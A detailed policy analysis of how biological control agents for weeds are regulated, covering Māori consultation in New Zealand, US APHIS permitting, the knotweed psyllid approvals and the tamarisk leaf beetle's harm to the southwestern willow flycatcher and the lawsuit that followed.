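Landcare Research tells applicants they must engage with relevant Māori groups before applying and summarise the results in the application. The EPA imposes this requirement. The Act does not require applicants to consult Māori, according to a 2010 High Court case that Environment Guide cites.

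Applicants have mostly consulted Māori through Te Herenga, a network of Māori environmental practitioners that the EPA runs. The network had between 80 and 170 members during most of these consultations, but Kirkpatrick found an average response rate of only 8 per cent across 37 applications from 1999 to 2022. On average, Māori made 9 per cent of the public submissions. Of the 51 Māori submissions on record, 26 came from Ngāi Tahu, the main iwi of the South Island, or its hapū.

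Some applicants have treated a lack of reply from Māori as approval. Māori who did reply rejected this interpretation, and several said they lacked the time or money to take part. The mistake could become more serious under the 2026 amendment bill, because officials who had to predict public interest might take a history of few replies as a lack of interest among Māori.

### Objections to three agents

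In 1999 Auckland's regional council applied to release a gall fly against mist flower, a Central American weed. Ngātiwai, an iwi north of Auckland, opposed the application. Kirkpatrick cites the regulator's decision, which records two objections: that people should not introduce exotic organisms for any purpose, and that the fly might harm native or culturally valued species. The regulator approved the release anyway, and the fly now lives in the Auckland region.

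In 2004, Māori made six of the 13 submissions on an application to release a moth against boneseed, a South African shrub. One Auckland hapū, Ngāti Whātua o Ōrākei, gave conditional support. The regulator's report recorded doubts about the host-specificity tests and a fear that the moth might mutate or evolve into a new species. Some mana whenua wanted notice of releases near their areas and suggested that the applicant pay for an independent reviewer of their choice. The monitoring plan included mana whenua among the participants. The moth was released in 2007.

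A committee from Ngāpuhi, a northern iwi, raised similar concerns in 2016 about a weevil proposed to control field horsetail. It wanted to be very certain that the weevil would leave native species alone, found the application's wording on risk too vague, and worried that nobody would hold the applicant responsible if the weevil became a pest. EPA staff applied some of the same Māori principles but viewed the weevil more favourably, arguing that an agent that restored the balance of nature could support spiritual health. The EPA approved the weevil, which was released in 2017.

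The Ngāpuhi committee also asked for monitoring, as many Māori respondents have. The EPA cannot require monitoring as part of a full approval, so those who want it depend on the applicant's promise. One Ngāi Tahu representative thought a project without money for monitoring did not have enough money to go ahead.

Host-specificity tests could address some of these concerns, for example by including more native plants, but they cannot answer others. When Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research (2015) collected iwi comments about moth plant, a climbing weed, people asked what happens to an organism's whakapapa when someone takes it from its home, and mentioned a protocol for relocating its mauri.

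### What local knowledge can add

Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research's *Māori Reference Group Report* (2015) provides the best evidence that engagement improves risk assessment. The group considered several proposed agents together. It supported the aims of biological control and accepted that direct harm to native plants was likely to be minimal, but it was more worried about indirect effects, which the tests did little to address.

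Members of the group knew of native animals that had come to depend on weeds. In some regions īnanga, a small native fish, spawned among tradescantia, a creeping weed that had replaced the native plants there. Ngāi Tahu had earlier reported that broom had become an important food for the kererū, a native pigeon. Feeding tests on insects in a quarantine laboratory cannot reveal either of these facts. The group still preferred native habitat to weeds, but it asked applicants to map each weed, describe any benefits to native species and explain what planting would replace it.

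By the time the group reported, three beetles that attack tradescantia had already been released, the first in 2011. Information of this kind is much more useful before anyone chooses an agent. The group's report supports asking local people early, but it gives no example of a decision that such an observation had changed, so it doesn't show how often their answers would affect the outcome.

Members also pointed out that local knowledge is hard to use in a national decision. Waikato iwi might consider the loss of īnanga spawning grounds more serious than other iwi or councils would. People who share what they know expect decision-makers to weigh it according to local customs and priorities, but a national committee must make one decision for the whole country.

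### The Auckland study

EPA approval allows a release anywhere in New Zealand, but regional councils usually choose the sites. Kirkpatrick studied how councils engage with Māori for Auckland Council, which wanted to improve its own programme. She reviewed past applications and surveyed the other councils in 2022, receiving 14 replies. Between December 2021 and November 2023, she and her colleagues also interviewed representatives of 18 of the 19 mana whenua groups that Auckland Council recognises. The interviews were held online and lasted one to two and a half hours. The interviewers first asked about pests and ways of controlling them, then gave a presentation on biological control and asked for views on it.

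Many representatives had not known how many agents had been released in the region, which the study puts at 27. Most were open to biological control but cautious, and only a few were clearly for or against it. They asked whether the insects would move to native plants once the weed declined, whether researchers had tested enough native species, and who would act if something went wrong. One representative said that an agency had stopped contacting the iwi as soon as it had permission for a release.

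The presentation reassured several of the mana whenua representatives, but it was given by staff of the council that ran the programme. Several representatives noticed that it included no examples of agents that had caused harm. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what mana whenua had not been told than of how much support a more balanced account would produce.

Kirkpatrick called the regional approach "ad hoc", and the survey supports her. When councils planned to release an agent that was new to their region, 10 of the 13 that answered the question contacted at least one Māori group, usually the one whose area included the site. Four councils always obtained agreement, five sometimes did and four never did. For agents already present in the region, only two of 14 councils contacted any Māori group, so an insect could arrive in an iwi's area without anyone having spoken to that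 iwi.

### Whether mana whenua should have a veto

Auckland Council now contacts the mana whenua whose areas overlap a proposed site and goes ahead only if none of them objects. Several releases have proceeded with agreement, and the council has halted others.

Some representatives also wanted Māori to share in national decisions, and considered their exclusion a violation of Article II of the Treaty. In its *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Policy 2025*, the tribal council Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu supports biological control in principle, but calls on the Crown to require the council's agreement before any new organism is released. It also asks applicants to engage early and cover the cost of taking part. In the council's *Environmental watchdogs*, a member named Ellison argues that the EPA's advisory committee cannot replace the iwi's own involvement.

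Their complaint has a sound legal basis, because a regulator that is allowed to give a factor no weight can listen carefully to an iwi, reject everything it asks for and still comply with section 6(d). The mist flower decision shows that a regulator can approve an agent despite an iwi's opposition.

If every iwi had a national veto, one refusal would bind all the others, including those that wanted the weed gone. Many applications would probably stall if the rule required explicit agreement from each iwi, because few groups have had the resources to reply. Refusing an agent could also lead to more herbicide spraying. All the Auckland representatives were concerned about broad-spectrum herbicides, although many said their iwi used them or saw a need for them in some places.

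Auckland's local veto avoids most of these problems but gives limited protection, because an insect released in one area can fly into the next. Several representatives recognised that if they wanted to clear weeds only by hand at a culturally significant site, they could not keep the agent out. Officials on Nevis and in Mexico faced the same problem across a national border.

Mana whenua could have more influence without a veto if they helped choose the targets and the native plants for testing, with funding for their time and an independent reviewer. Māori respondents have asked for all of these. Researchers can easily add a plant to the test list before experiments begin, but adding one after an application reaches a hearing could delay the decision by months.

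## The United States: plant pest permits, expert advice and environmental review

US law treats a weed-eating insect as a plant pest because it eats plants. With few exceptions, nobody may import one, move it between states or release it without a permit from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 gives the department power over "any enemy, antagonist, or competitor used to control a plant pest or noxious weed". Issuing a release permit counts as a federal action, so APHIS must first comply with the laws on endangered species and environmental review, which takes up much of the time needed to process an application.

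In the 2000 Act, Congress also found that biological control is often desirable and low-risk, and that the department should facilitate it whenever feasible. APHIS pays for research on new agents and helps to distribute approved ones, so the permitting branch that decides which agents to approve is part of an agency that has an interest in the method's success.

### Permits for each move

An applicant needs permission to import a live agent, to carry it across a state line, to keep it in quarantine after an earlier permit expires, and to take it out of containment. If a permit that requires containment expires and the holder has no new one, the holder must destroy the insects. Taking them out of containment without safeguards such as escape-proof packaging counts as a release.

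The receiving state must also approve the permit. California, for example, itself assessed the knotweed psyllid, a sap-sucking insect that APHIS had approved in 2020. *Aphalara itadori* (2024), by the state's agriculture department (CDFA), gave the insect the lowest of three risk scores for host range. An agent may still spread from a neighbour into a state that has refused it, as the houndstongue weevil did into the United States.

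### Advice from the Technical Advisory Group

The Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds reviews proposals for first releases. It began in 1957 as a subcommittee of five federal agencies, and advised researchers on whether everyone regarded a plant as a weed and which other plants to test. It later began reviewing the evidence for releases too. APHIS now seeks one member from each of 13 federal agencies, including the Fish and Wildlife Service, and may add members from the National Plant Board, which represents state plant health officials, and the Weed Science Society of America.

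Researchers should send the group their list of test plants before they begin host-specificity testing, even if they have not yet chosen an agent. Members can suggest additions and identify people who value the target. After the tests, the researchers submit a petition for release, and each member recommends release, release with reservations, or refusal.

The chair, whom the members elect, combines these views into one recommendation. According to APHIS's January 2025 manual, the chair checks each objection against the data, drops those the data do not support, and asks the reviewer and researcher to discuss any that remain. The recommendation need not follow the majority, so the group may recommend refusal even if eight members favour release and four oppose it. It may also recommend release despite one member's unresolved objection. This gives the chair wide discretion. If a member misses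 the deadline without asking for an extension, the chair assumes that the member's organisation does not oppose the petition.

The group only advises, and APHIS decides whether the application should continue. The two have usually agreed. If APHIS declines, it gives its reasons, and the researchers can run more tests and submit an amended petition.

### Endangered species, tribes and the environmental assessment

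Under the Endangered Species Act, APHIS must ensure that a release is unlikely to jeopardise any species on the federal list. It first judges the effect itself, and if it expects none, it need not consult anyone. If the agent may affect a listed species but is unlikely to harm it, APHIS sends a biological assessment to the Fish and Wildlife Service and waits for written agreement. If harm is likely, APHIS must enter a longer, formal consultation, which it typically avoids unless the harm is doubtful or very limited. An application can stall for years while APHIS prepares the assessment and waits for a reply, even though the Service does not issue the permit.

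APHIS also writes to Native American tribes in any area the agent is likely to inhabit or affect. If a tribal government asks for consultation, APHIS pauses work on the release until the consultation ends, but the manual does not give the tribe a veto.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires APHIS to examine the likely environmental effects of a release before it issues a permit. Agency scientists prepare an environmental assessment, a fairly short document that compares the release with doing nothing. If APHIS reaches a finding of no significant impact after the 30-day comment period, it can issue the permit. Otherwise it must prepare a full environmental impact statement before it can approve the release.

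That second route has been largely theoretical. In an earlier version of its permitting instructions, APHIS said that it typically does not support an agent if significant impacts are possible, and so would not prepare a full statement. The 2025 manual omits this. Officially, the finding determines only how much analysis the law requires, but under the earlier policy it also worked as a safety standard, because an agent that might do significant harm would not get a permit even if its target was doing far more harm.

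### The knotweed psyllid, 2012–2020

Japanese knotweed, giant knotweed and their hybrid, Bohemian knotweed, crowd out native plants along North American rivers. Their roots reach three metres down, so people usually have to spray the plants year after year. Washington State had spent more than $30 million on controlling knotweed over 15 years, according to Capital Press's *Oregon, Washington enlist tiny ally in fight against knotweed* (2020).

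Researchers proposed releasing two Japanese populations of the psyllid *Aphalara itadori*. The one from Kyushu, in the south, does best on Japanese and Bohemian knotweed, and the one from Hokkaido, in the north, does best on giant knotweed. Approval came eight years after the petition.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Researchers submit the petition |
| October 2013 | The advisory group recommends release |
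| October 2016 | APHIS completes its biological assessment of listed species |
| April 2018 | The Fish and Wildlife Service agrees that harm to them is unlikely |
| May 2019 | APHIS publishes the environmental assessment for comment |
| November 2020 | APHIS announces its finding of no significant impact |

APHIS's *Field Release of the Knotweed Psyllid Aphalara itadori* (2020), the final environmental assessment, reports tests on 70 plant species and varieties. The plants included the three target weeds, six ornamental varieties of them and 54 other members of their family. In the no-choice tests, researchers caged five pairs of psyllids on a plant for five days, then kept the plant for six to eight weeks to see whether any offspring reached adulthood. A few offspring did so on several non-target plants. Researchers studied three of these plants further: buckwheat, a minor crop; fringed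 bindweed, a native vine; and creeping wirevine, an introduced ornamental.

The evidence on buckwheat was strong. Given a choice, female psyllids laid at least 92 per cent of their eggs on knotweed. Researchers also placed buckwheat beside a knotweed stand in England where the psyllid was already living outdoors. They found 165 eggs on the buckwheat, but only two of the young were alive after three weeks and none after six. In the laboratory, researchers tried ten times to maintain a population on buckwheat, but no population grew and only one reached a third generation.

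The evidence on the other two plants was less clear. One caged population on creeping wirevine grew from three adults to 13 and then 56 before the plants died back. APHIS later overstated this result when it told commenters that the psyllid could not persist on non-target plants, though this matters little because creeping wirevine is an ornamental of limited value. Fringed bindweed matters more, because three states list it as threatened or endangered. The assessment notes that it does not grow in the West, where the first releases would take place, but also accepts that releasing an agent at one site amounts to releasing it everywhere with suitable hosts and climate. It is more reassuring that females offered both fringed bindweed and knotweed laid 98 per cent of their eggs on knotweed.

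Another 21 plants from the knotweed family were on the federal list or about to be added. Researchers tested those at risk or used close relatives in their place, and APHIS concluded that the psyllid was unlikely to harm any of them.

The assessment lists Oregon State University and CABI among the organisations whose staff helped prepare it. Both had tested the psyllid in their quarantine laboratories, so they knew the insect unusually well but were also helping to judge their own evidence.

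### What the beekeepers obtained

When APHIS (2019) published the draft assessment, it announced that it would approve the psyllid unless the public raised "significant concerns". It received 220 comments in the first 30 days. After a request for more time, it accepted comments for another 60 days and received 80 more. Of the 300 comments, 169 supported the release and 131 opposed it or raised concerns, mainly about bees.

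Knotweed flowers late in the season, when bees have few other sources of nectar, and beekeepers rely on it to build up their colonies for winter. They also sell the honey. APHIS replied that the psyllid would thin the knotweed over many years without eliminating it, and that the herbicides already in use could harm bees directly. It also expected native plants to return and feed pollinators for more of the year.

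The first two points are convincing. The third is less certain, because APHIS conceded that other invasive plants might take over some sites and that replanting, which it said was not its job, might be necessary. Some commenters did not want the insect on their land. APHIS answered that releases would need the landowner's approval, and that anyone who managed knotweed for bees could easily control psyllids that arrived later. Such control would probably mean spraying insecticide on the plants where the bees feed.

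Others complained that APHIS had done too little to publicize the proposal. The agency replied that interested parties had to take some responsibility for following federal notices. The advisory group is supposed to identify conflicts over a target early, but beekeepers have no seat on it. They received this formal chance to comment more than five years after the group recommended release.

None of the objections changed the decision, and APHIS saw no need for special permit conditions. Unlike the Australian inquiry into Paterson's curse, APHIS did not quantify the costs and benefits, so it never estimated what the beekeepers might lose. It pointed out that refusing the permit might not keep the psyllid out, because Canada had already released it. The psyllid had not established there by early 2020, but it could eventually cross the border.

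### The Murakami population, 2021–2026

The 2020 approval covered only the Kyushu and Hokkaido populations, and both had spent more than a decade in laboratories. In June 2021 an applicant asked to release psyllids from Murakami, Japan. These insects came from a climate more like that of the main American infestations, had recently lived in the wild and did particularly well on Bohemian knotweed, the most abundant type in the United States.

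APHIS treated the request as a new decision and published a supplemental assessment in February 2023. It received nine comments by the 13 March deadline, all supportive. One commenter suggested starting with gradual, monitored releases, which APHIS already planned to do. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment* (2026) announced the approval in June 2026, five years after the request and more than three years after the comment period closed, but does not explain the wait.

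APHIS had good reason to assess the new population separately, as experience with the gorse pod moth in New Zealand had shown. But it could build on the earlier tests, so five years is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. The 2020 and 2026 approvals exclude Alaska, for which APHIS has issued a separate assessment and finding of no significant impact.

### Lawsuits and the new review rules

Once APHIS has approved a release, an opponent with enough at stake can sue. The environmental review law offers limited help because it controls how an agency makes decisions but does not forbid harmful ones. A court can set aside a finding of no significant impact if APHIS ignored an important effect or failed to explain its conclusion, but APHIS can then correct the analysis and approve the same insect again. The Endangered Species Act restricts the harm itself, so it gives an opponent a stronger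 argument, but only if a listed species is at risk.

To be effective, a lawsuit also has to succeed before the insect spreads. APHIS eventually revoked its permits for the tamarisk leaf beetle, but by then the beetle had spread far beyond its release sites.

Three changes in 2025 and 2026 have weakened opponents' position. In 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions in an environmental review. A beekeeper who sued APHIS for underestimating the value of knotweed would therefore probably lose if the agency had considered the point and responded reasonably.

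The government has also replaced the rules for these reviews. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the national regulations, effective 11 April 2025. According to USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), the department replaced the separate procedures of seven of its agencies, including APHIS, with an interim rule issued on 3 July 2025. It made the rule final, with minor changes, on 3 April 2026. The department received about 6,075 submissions on the interim rule, some 5,020 of them identical form letters.

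The new rules weaken the guarantee of public comment. *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the department is now required to invite comments only when it announces that it will prepare a full impact statement. Biological control releases normally receive the shorter assessment, so on this reading the public has no guaranteed right to comment on them. In mid-2026 APHIS still stated on its environmental review web page that it must offer opportunities for public comment, and that autumn it accepted comments on the petition for a wasp to control the cactus moth. But if APHIS did not invite comments on a future agent, an objector would now find it harder to argue in court that the omission was unlawful.

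eCFR's *National Environment Policy Act* (2026), the text of the new rules, also tells officials how to decide whether an effect is significant. They must compare the unavoidable effects of acting with those of not acting, which helps applicants whose target is doing serious damage. They must also consider any irreversible commitment of "a Federal resource". That phrase suits the felling of a national forest better than the establishment of an insect, so the rules give little guidance on how much an agent's permanence should count.

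A first release of a foreign agent should still need an environmental assessment. The rules exempt releases of organisms that are native or already established, an exemption APHIS originally wrote. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a new population of an established species. If it did, a case like Murakami could avoid an assessment even if the new population had a different host range.

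The new rules may do little to speed up the approval of new agents. Of the psyllid's eight years, four and a half passed between the advisory group's recommendation and the wildlife service's agreement, and the new rules do not change the Endangered Species Act. APHIS completed the Murakami approval under the former rules, so it is not evidence of how the new ones affect speed.

### Agents that attack insects

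Like the treaty behind ISPM 3, the plant pest law is poorly suited to regulating parasitic wasps, because they don't eat plants. The Plant Protection Act's definition of a biological control organism covers enemies of both plant pests and weeds, but APHIS says its authority over biological control agents depends on the risk they pose to plants. Most wasps pose little or no such risk.

The advisory group does not fill this gap, since it reviews only agents that attack weeds. APHIS nevertheless carries out environmental assessments for some agents that attack insects. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Environmental Assessment* (2024) announced a finding of no significant impact for *Psyllaephagus euphyllurae*, an enemy of the olive psyllid. APHIS also assessed *Aphelinus hordei*, a tiny wasp that specialises in the Russian wheat aphid.

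These assessments can consider harm to native insects, even though the plant pest law concerns plants. But APHIS prepares them because it is deciding whether to issue a permit. If an agent posed no risk to plants and a court held that APHIS could not require a permit, there would be no federal permit decision to trigger the environmental assessment or the endangered species consultation. A private breeder could then release the wasp without federal review, unless another law applied.

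## The tamarisk leaf beetle: permits revoked after the insect had spread

The tamarisk leaf beetle feeds on tamarisk, as its American sponsors intended. The dispute was over an indirect non-target effect on an endangered songbird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, rather than over the beetle's host range. Tamarisk, also called saltcedar, is a Eurasian tree introduced to the United States in the early 1800s that now lines many south-western rivers. The flycatcher nests in it, and when beetles strip the leaves in midsummer, they expose the nests to predators and heat. APHIS cancelled every release permit in 2010, nine years after the first open releases, but the beetle kept spreading.

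*Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, a 24 July 2017 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, recounts the approvals in detail and decides what APHIS was obliged to do for the bird afterwards.

### Safeguards for a bird that nests in the weed

Efforts to control tamarisk began in the 1940s, and many aimed to free more water for human use, according to McLeod's *Unintended consequences* (2018). The Department of Agriculture began research on biological control of tamarisk in 1986, hoping that native plants would return as the tamarisk thinned.

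The department had scheduled the first release for June 1995, but early that year the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the flycatcher as endangered. Dams, water diversions and other changes had destroyed much of the willow thicket where the bird used to nest, and it had begun nesting in tamarisk. The Service's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher (Empidonax traillii extimus) 5-Year Status Review* (2025) cites an estimate that 62 per cent of flycatcher territories include a substantial proportion of tamarisk. The department therefore had to consult the Service before releasing an insect that would defoliate tamarisk.

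In 1997 the department proposed these safeguards:

- It would put cages at least 200 miles (about 320 kilometres) from any tamarisk where flycatchers nested, and none in Arizona or southern Nevada.
- It would watch the beetles in cages for a year before releasing them into open fields.
- It would monitor them for another two or three years before any general release, and review the results to see whether remedial work was needed first.
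- A consortium of agencies would follow progress and could recommend suppressing the beetles or replanting native vegetation.

The Service agreed in December 1998 that harm to the flycatcher was unlikely. It was still unsure how fast the beetles would travel and whether they could live farther south, but it accepted the project because of these conditions. The department made its finding of no significant impact in July 1999. It began issuing permits for cages that month and permits for open release a year later.

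The conditions controlled where people put the beetles. To predict where the beetles would go next, the department assumed that they would spread slowly and could not persist south of 37° north, roughly the border between Utah and Arizona.

### Why the beetles crossed the line

The department had good evidence for the first assumption when it adopted it. The first beetles came from north-western China and Kazakhstan, and they stopped breeding and went dormant when daylight fell below about 14 hours and 40 minutes. South of about 36° north, even the longest day is shorter than that, so the beetles went dormant while the tamarisk was still green. Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues (2021), in *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)*, report that the early releases failed south of 38° north in California and Texas.

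But the threshold is inherited, and as the beetles spread south it evolved toward shorter days, so they stayed active for more of the southern summer. *Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost* (Fernandez 2012) quoted Tom Dudley of the University of California, Santa Barbara, calling this "one of the clearest cases of rapid evolution". The article presented it as good news, because the beetles were eating more tamarisk. Stahlke and colleagues know of no agent whose fundamental host range has evolved, but the beetle could harm the flycatcher just by living farther south, without any change in diet.

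The department was also releasing more than one kind of beetle. Because the northern insects had failed in the south, its researchers collected others from Crete, Tunisia and Uzbekistan and released them in Texas from 2003. Specialists treated them all as forms of one species until a 2009 revision separated them into four. *Seasonal Adaptations to Day Length in Ecotypes of Diorhabda spp* (2010), a field study of these forms, reports that southern beetles produced up to four generations at sites south of 38°, and northern ones only one or two.

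The court accepted that the department had used the science of the time, which did not distinguish the strains. That seems too generous, because the researchers had chosen the southern beetles hoping they would live where the northern ones could not, and in 2003 and 2004 the Service agreed to trial sites to test whether beetles could breed south of 37°N. The limit was a reasonable estimate for the northern beetle at first, but the department should not have applied it to every beetle it was releasing.

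The second assumption also failed. The beetles gather in large numbers, strip the trees and move on together when food runs short. They have spread about 25 miles (40 kilometres) a year.

### From Delta to St George

Utah state and local officials also collected beetles from Delta, a site connected with a 1999 permit, and released them near St George, in the state's south-western corner, where flycatchers nest along the Virgin River. Consortium members had agreed in 1999 that nobody would redistribute the insects without a federal permit. But the officials moved the beetles within one state, and APHIS's power to restrict movement applies mainly between states.

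A federal employee gave a talk on the beetle's benefits before a release at St George. The parties to the lawsuit disagreed about whether the employee had encouraged people to get around the rules or had only explained them and declined to help.

The department knew of a release there by 2005, because it gave that as its reason for leaving Utah out of a second, larger programme. The Service had already asked for a contingency plan in case the beetles spread faster than expected. APHIS responded in March 2004 with a monitoring plan and promised to work with land managers on restoration if monitoring showed a need. But in its final 2005 assessment it still assumed that the beetles would spread slowly and stay north of 37°N, which it also took to be roughly the northern edge of the flycatcher's range. St George is at about 37°N, so even a small error put nesting birds at risk.

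The Service again agreed that harm was unlikely. It recorded that APHIS would plan any replanting at its own release sites, and that landowners and managers elsewhere would be solely responsible for unexpected effects. Releases began in August 2005 in 13 states, from Washington to Missouri, and APHIS eventually set up 48 sites where beetles could multiply for redistribution.

### The memo of 15 June 2010

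In September 2008 the department learned that beetles had reached the flycatcher's critical habitat, the areas the government has designated as essential to the species. Five months later, scientists at a conference in Reno reported beetles breeding as far south as 32° north, about the latitude of Tucson. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued in March 2009 because APHIS had not reopened its consultation with the Service. A few months after the conference, APHIS formally asked to reopen it.

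That summer the beetles defoliated tamarisk around St George at the height of the nesting season. *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025* (Edwards and Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 13 per cent of nests there succeeded in 2009, down from 70 per cent the year before.

APHIS announced its response in a memo to state officials, Dowdy (2010), in *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix species)*. It took five actions:

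1. It ended its programme in the 13 states but kept surveying the release sites.
2. It stopped issuing permits for cage and greenhouse studies outside containment facilities.
3. It stopped issuing permits to move beetles between states or release them.
4. It cancelled all existing permits for interstate movement and release.
5. It refused to authorise any release from containment or field cages, though existing work inside containment could continue.

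Dowdy warned that unauthorised collection, interstate transport and release could bring penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. He left open the possibility of resuming the programme if APHIS and the Service could resolve the danger to endangered species. The Wildlife Management Institute's *Saltcedar, Flycatcher and Saltcedar Leaf Beetle* (2010) called the programme that APHIS had shut down "highly successful". That description is accurate if success means defoliating tamarisk.

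The five actions applied only to people, and by then the beetles could spread without human help. APHIS judged eradication impractical because it would be expensive, would probably fail and would be likely to harm other species. APHIS also said it could not attempt eradication alone. It later decided against a quarantine on moving beetles between states because people could still move them within a state and the affected states were unlikely to cooperate.

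### What the court decided

The Center for Biological Diversity sued again in September 2013, together with the Maricopa Audubon Society and Robin Silver. The court announced its decision in 2016 and gave its reasons in the 2017 order. The plaintiffs won one of their five claims.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APHIS put the flycatcher in jeopardy by ending the programme without repairing the damage | Rejected | Ending a dangerous programme protected the bird, and state and local officials had moved the beetles without federal authority |
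| 2. APHIS had no programme to conserve the flycatcher | Upheld | Cancelling permits prevented further releases but did nothing to conserve a bird that was still endangered |
| 3. The 2010 consultation should have covered all the earlier releases | Rejected | APHIS could decide what its assessment covered, and there had been no formal consultation to reopen |
| 4. APHIS broke its promises to repair damage | Rejected | Its commitments covered only the 2005 release sites, which were north of 37° |
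| 5. APHIS should have updated its environmental reviews | Rejected | The duty to update applies to full impact statements, and only while major federal action remains |

APHIS's mistaken predictions helped it win the third and fifth claims. Because it had concluded in 1999 and 2005 that serious harm was unlikely, it had never entered formal consultation or written a full impact statement, so it had neither of these to reopen when the conclusions proved wrong. If it had foreseen the danger and gone ahead anyway, it would have had more legal duties afterwards. The fourth claim failed for a similar reason, because APHIS had promised to restore only the places where it expected the beetles to stay.

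The successful claim relied on section 7(a)(1) of the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to carry out programmes to conserve listed species. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada said this section did not explicitly require APHIS to repair the damage its beetles had done, although the damage made conservation more urgent. APHIS owed the duty only because the flycatcher was listed, so the same harm to an unlisted bird would not have supported this claim.

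### The conservation programme of 2019

In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada gave APHIS 15 months to adopt a conservation programme and told it to report every six months. The court's *Remedial Order* listed measures that APHIS had to consider, including mapping the remaining habitat, discouraging people from moving beetles within states, and funding mass planting of willows and cottonwoods at sites the beetles had invaded or were likely to invade within three years. APHIS could decide which to adopt.

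APHIS met the deadline. Its *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019) committed the agency to paying for surveys of flycatchers and beetles, habitat models based on satellite images, and a public collection of restoration research in the first year. It would consider habitat projects in later years if it found suitable partners and money. APHIS explained that it does not manage land and cannot compel anyone to change their water use, so it could get trees planted only by working with others.

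According to the Service's 2025 review, APHIS funded an online habitat model, beetle monitoring and the trapping of cowbirds, which lay their eggs in flycatchers' nests. These measures can help the birds that remain and show where planting is most needed, but they do not replace lost nesting trees. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, another agency in the same department, had done more for habitat. Between October 2011 and September 2018, it paid landowners about $6 million to improve 13,384 acres (5,400 hectares) for the flycatcher.

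### Beetle and bird in 2025

Beetles now live across the flycatcher's breeding range, except perhaps in coastal California. *Tamarisk biocontrol using tamarisk beetles* (Paxton, Theimer and Sogge, 2011) used nesting records and the timing of defoliation to simulate how the beetles might affect flycatcher numbers. It predicted more abandoned and raided nests at first, then a longer decline in habitat quality. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service considers that prediction accurate, although the effects have varied from place to place.

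Flycatchers have done best where willows grew nearby. At St George they moved to willow-dominated sites in 2010, and breeding improved. In 2018 and 2019, beetles defoliated the tamarisk there in early July, which reduced the flycatchers' breeding success. In 2025 the beetles did no visible damage until mid-August, after the flycatchers had finished nesting. Edwards and Woodhouse counted 13 territories that year, the most since 2014, and two-thirds of the nests succeeded.

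Farther down the Virgin River, at Mormon Mesa in Nevada, the birds had no willows to move to. After two years of defoliation, 84 per cent of the tamarisk had died back and the flycatcher population had shrunk. At Topock Marsh on the lower Colorado River, flycatchers had held territories every year for more than two decades. Beetles arrived in 2017, and by 2024 surveyors found no territories there or anywhere else on the river below Hoover Dam. The beetles were only partly responsible, because that population had been declining since 2004 and had also suffered from fires and changes in river flow.

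The total number of territories has not collapsed. Surveyors recorded 1,360 in 2023, compared with 940 in 2013, though they did not search the same places equally each year. But 82 per cent of the 2023 territories were in the largest populations of the Gila and Rio Grande basins, and beetles have only recently reached the Arizona populations that depend most on tamarisk. *New Locality for the Tamarisk (Tamarix spp.) Biological Agent Diorhabda spp* (Mahoney, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports extensive defoliation on the Gila near Safford, Arizona, at almost 33° north.

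In May 2025 a fire burned 3,294 acres (1,330 hectares) of mostly tamarisk farther along the Gila, near Fort Thomas. Surveyors had counted 331 flycatcher territories on preserves in the area the year before. Beetles had periodically defoliated the trees there, which leaves dead leaves and twigs that make fires more intense. Low groundwater and tamarisk's flammability also increase the risk, and the Service does not say that the beetles caused the loss. It expects the largest populations to shrink but not disappear, and it has kept the flycatcher on the endangered list. New Mexico cattle growers challenged the Service's view that the bird is a distinct subspecies, but a federal appeals court upheld that view in August 2025.

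Two of the tamarisk leaf beetle species spread through the lower Rio Grande, met in 2019 and then largely disappeared. Researchers do not know whether competition, interbreeding or poor adaptation caused the decline, or whether the same thing could happen in Arizona.

### Was replanting the missing step?

Supporters of the beetle reply that tamarisk is poor habitat in most places and that its decline gives native plants a chance to return. Tim Graham, a retired insect ecologist who monitored the beetles around Moab, Utah, makes this case in *One Utah man's quest to track the bugs fighting invasive trees*. He says dead tamarisk leaves light and other resources for other plants, and calls the result "about as good a success as we could expect". USGS data for 2013 to 2023 also show modest reductions in water use at 52 per cent of the defoliated sites studied in the Colorado River Basin.

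On this view, the mistake was letting the beetles arrive before anyone had planted replacements for the tamarisk. Stahlke and colleagues describe the challenge as coordinating restoration with the tamarisk's decline. In 1997 the department had proposed that any necessary replanting happen several years before the beetles were due. But it left manual replanting to the agencies that managed each site, and the beetles reached St George earlier than anyone had planned for.

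Earlier planting might have created new breeding habitat for flycatchers, as a restored site at St George shows. Between 2011 and 2013, Utah's wildlife agency and its partners removed some of the tamarisk from a stretch of river where no flycatchers lived, planted willows and redirected water into the area. Flycatchers have bred there every year since 2021, eight years after the work ended, and five females nested there in 2025. That delay is a strong argument for planting well before an agent arrives.

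The claim that tamarisk is poor habitat is less well supported, at least for the flycatcher. Edwards and Woodhouse think flycatchers prefer tamarisk when it keeps its leaves, because it hides nests better than willow does. In the three best years for nesting success at St George, the birds built more than 90 per cent of their nests in tamarisk. The population is small, and other conditions also varied between years, but the record gives little reason to think the birds were doing badly in tamarisk before the beetles came.

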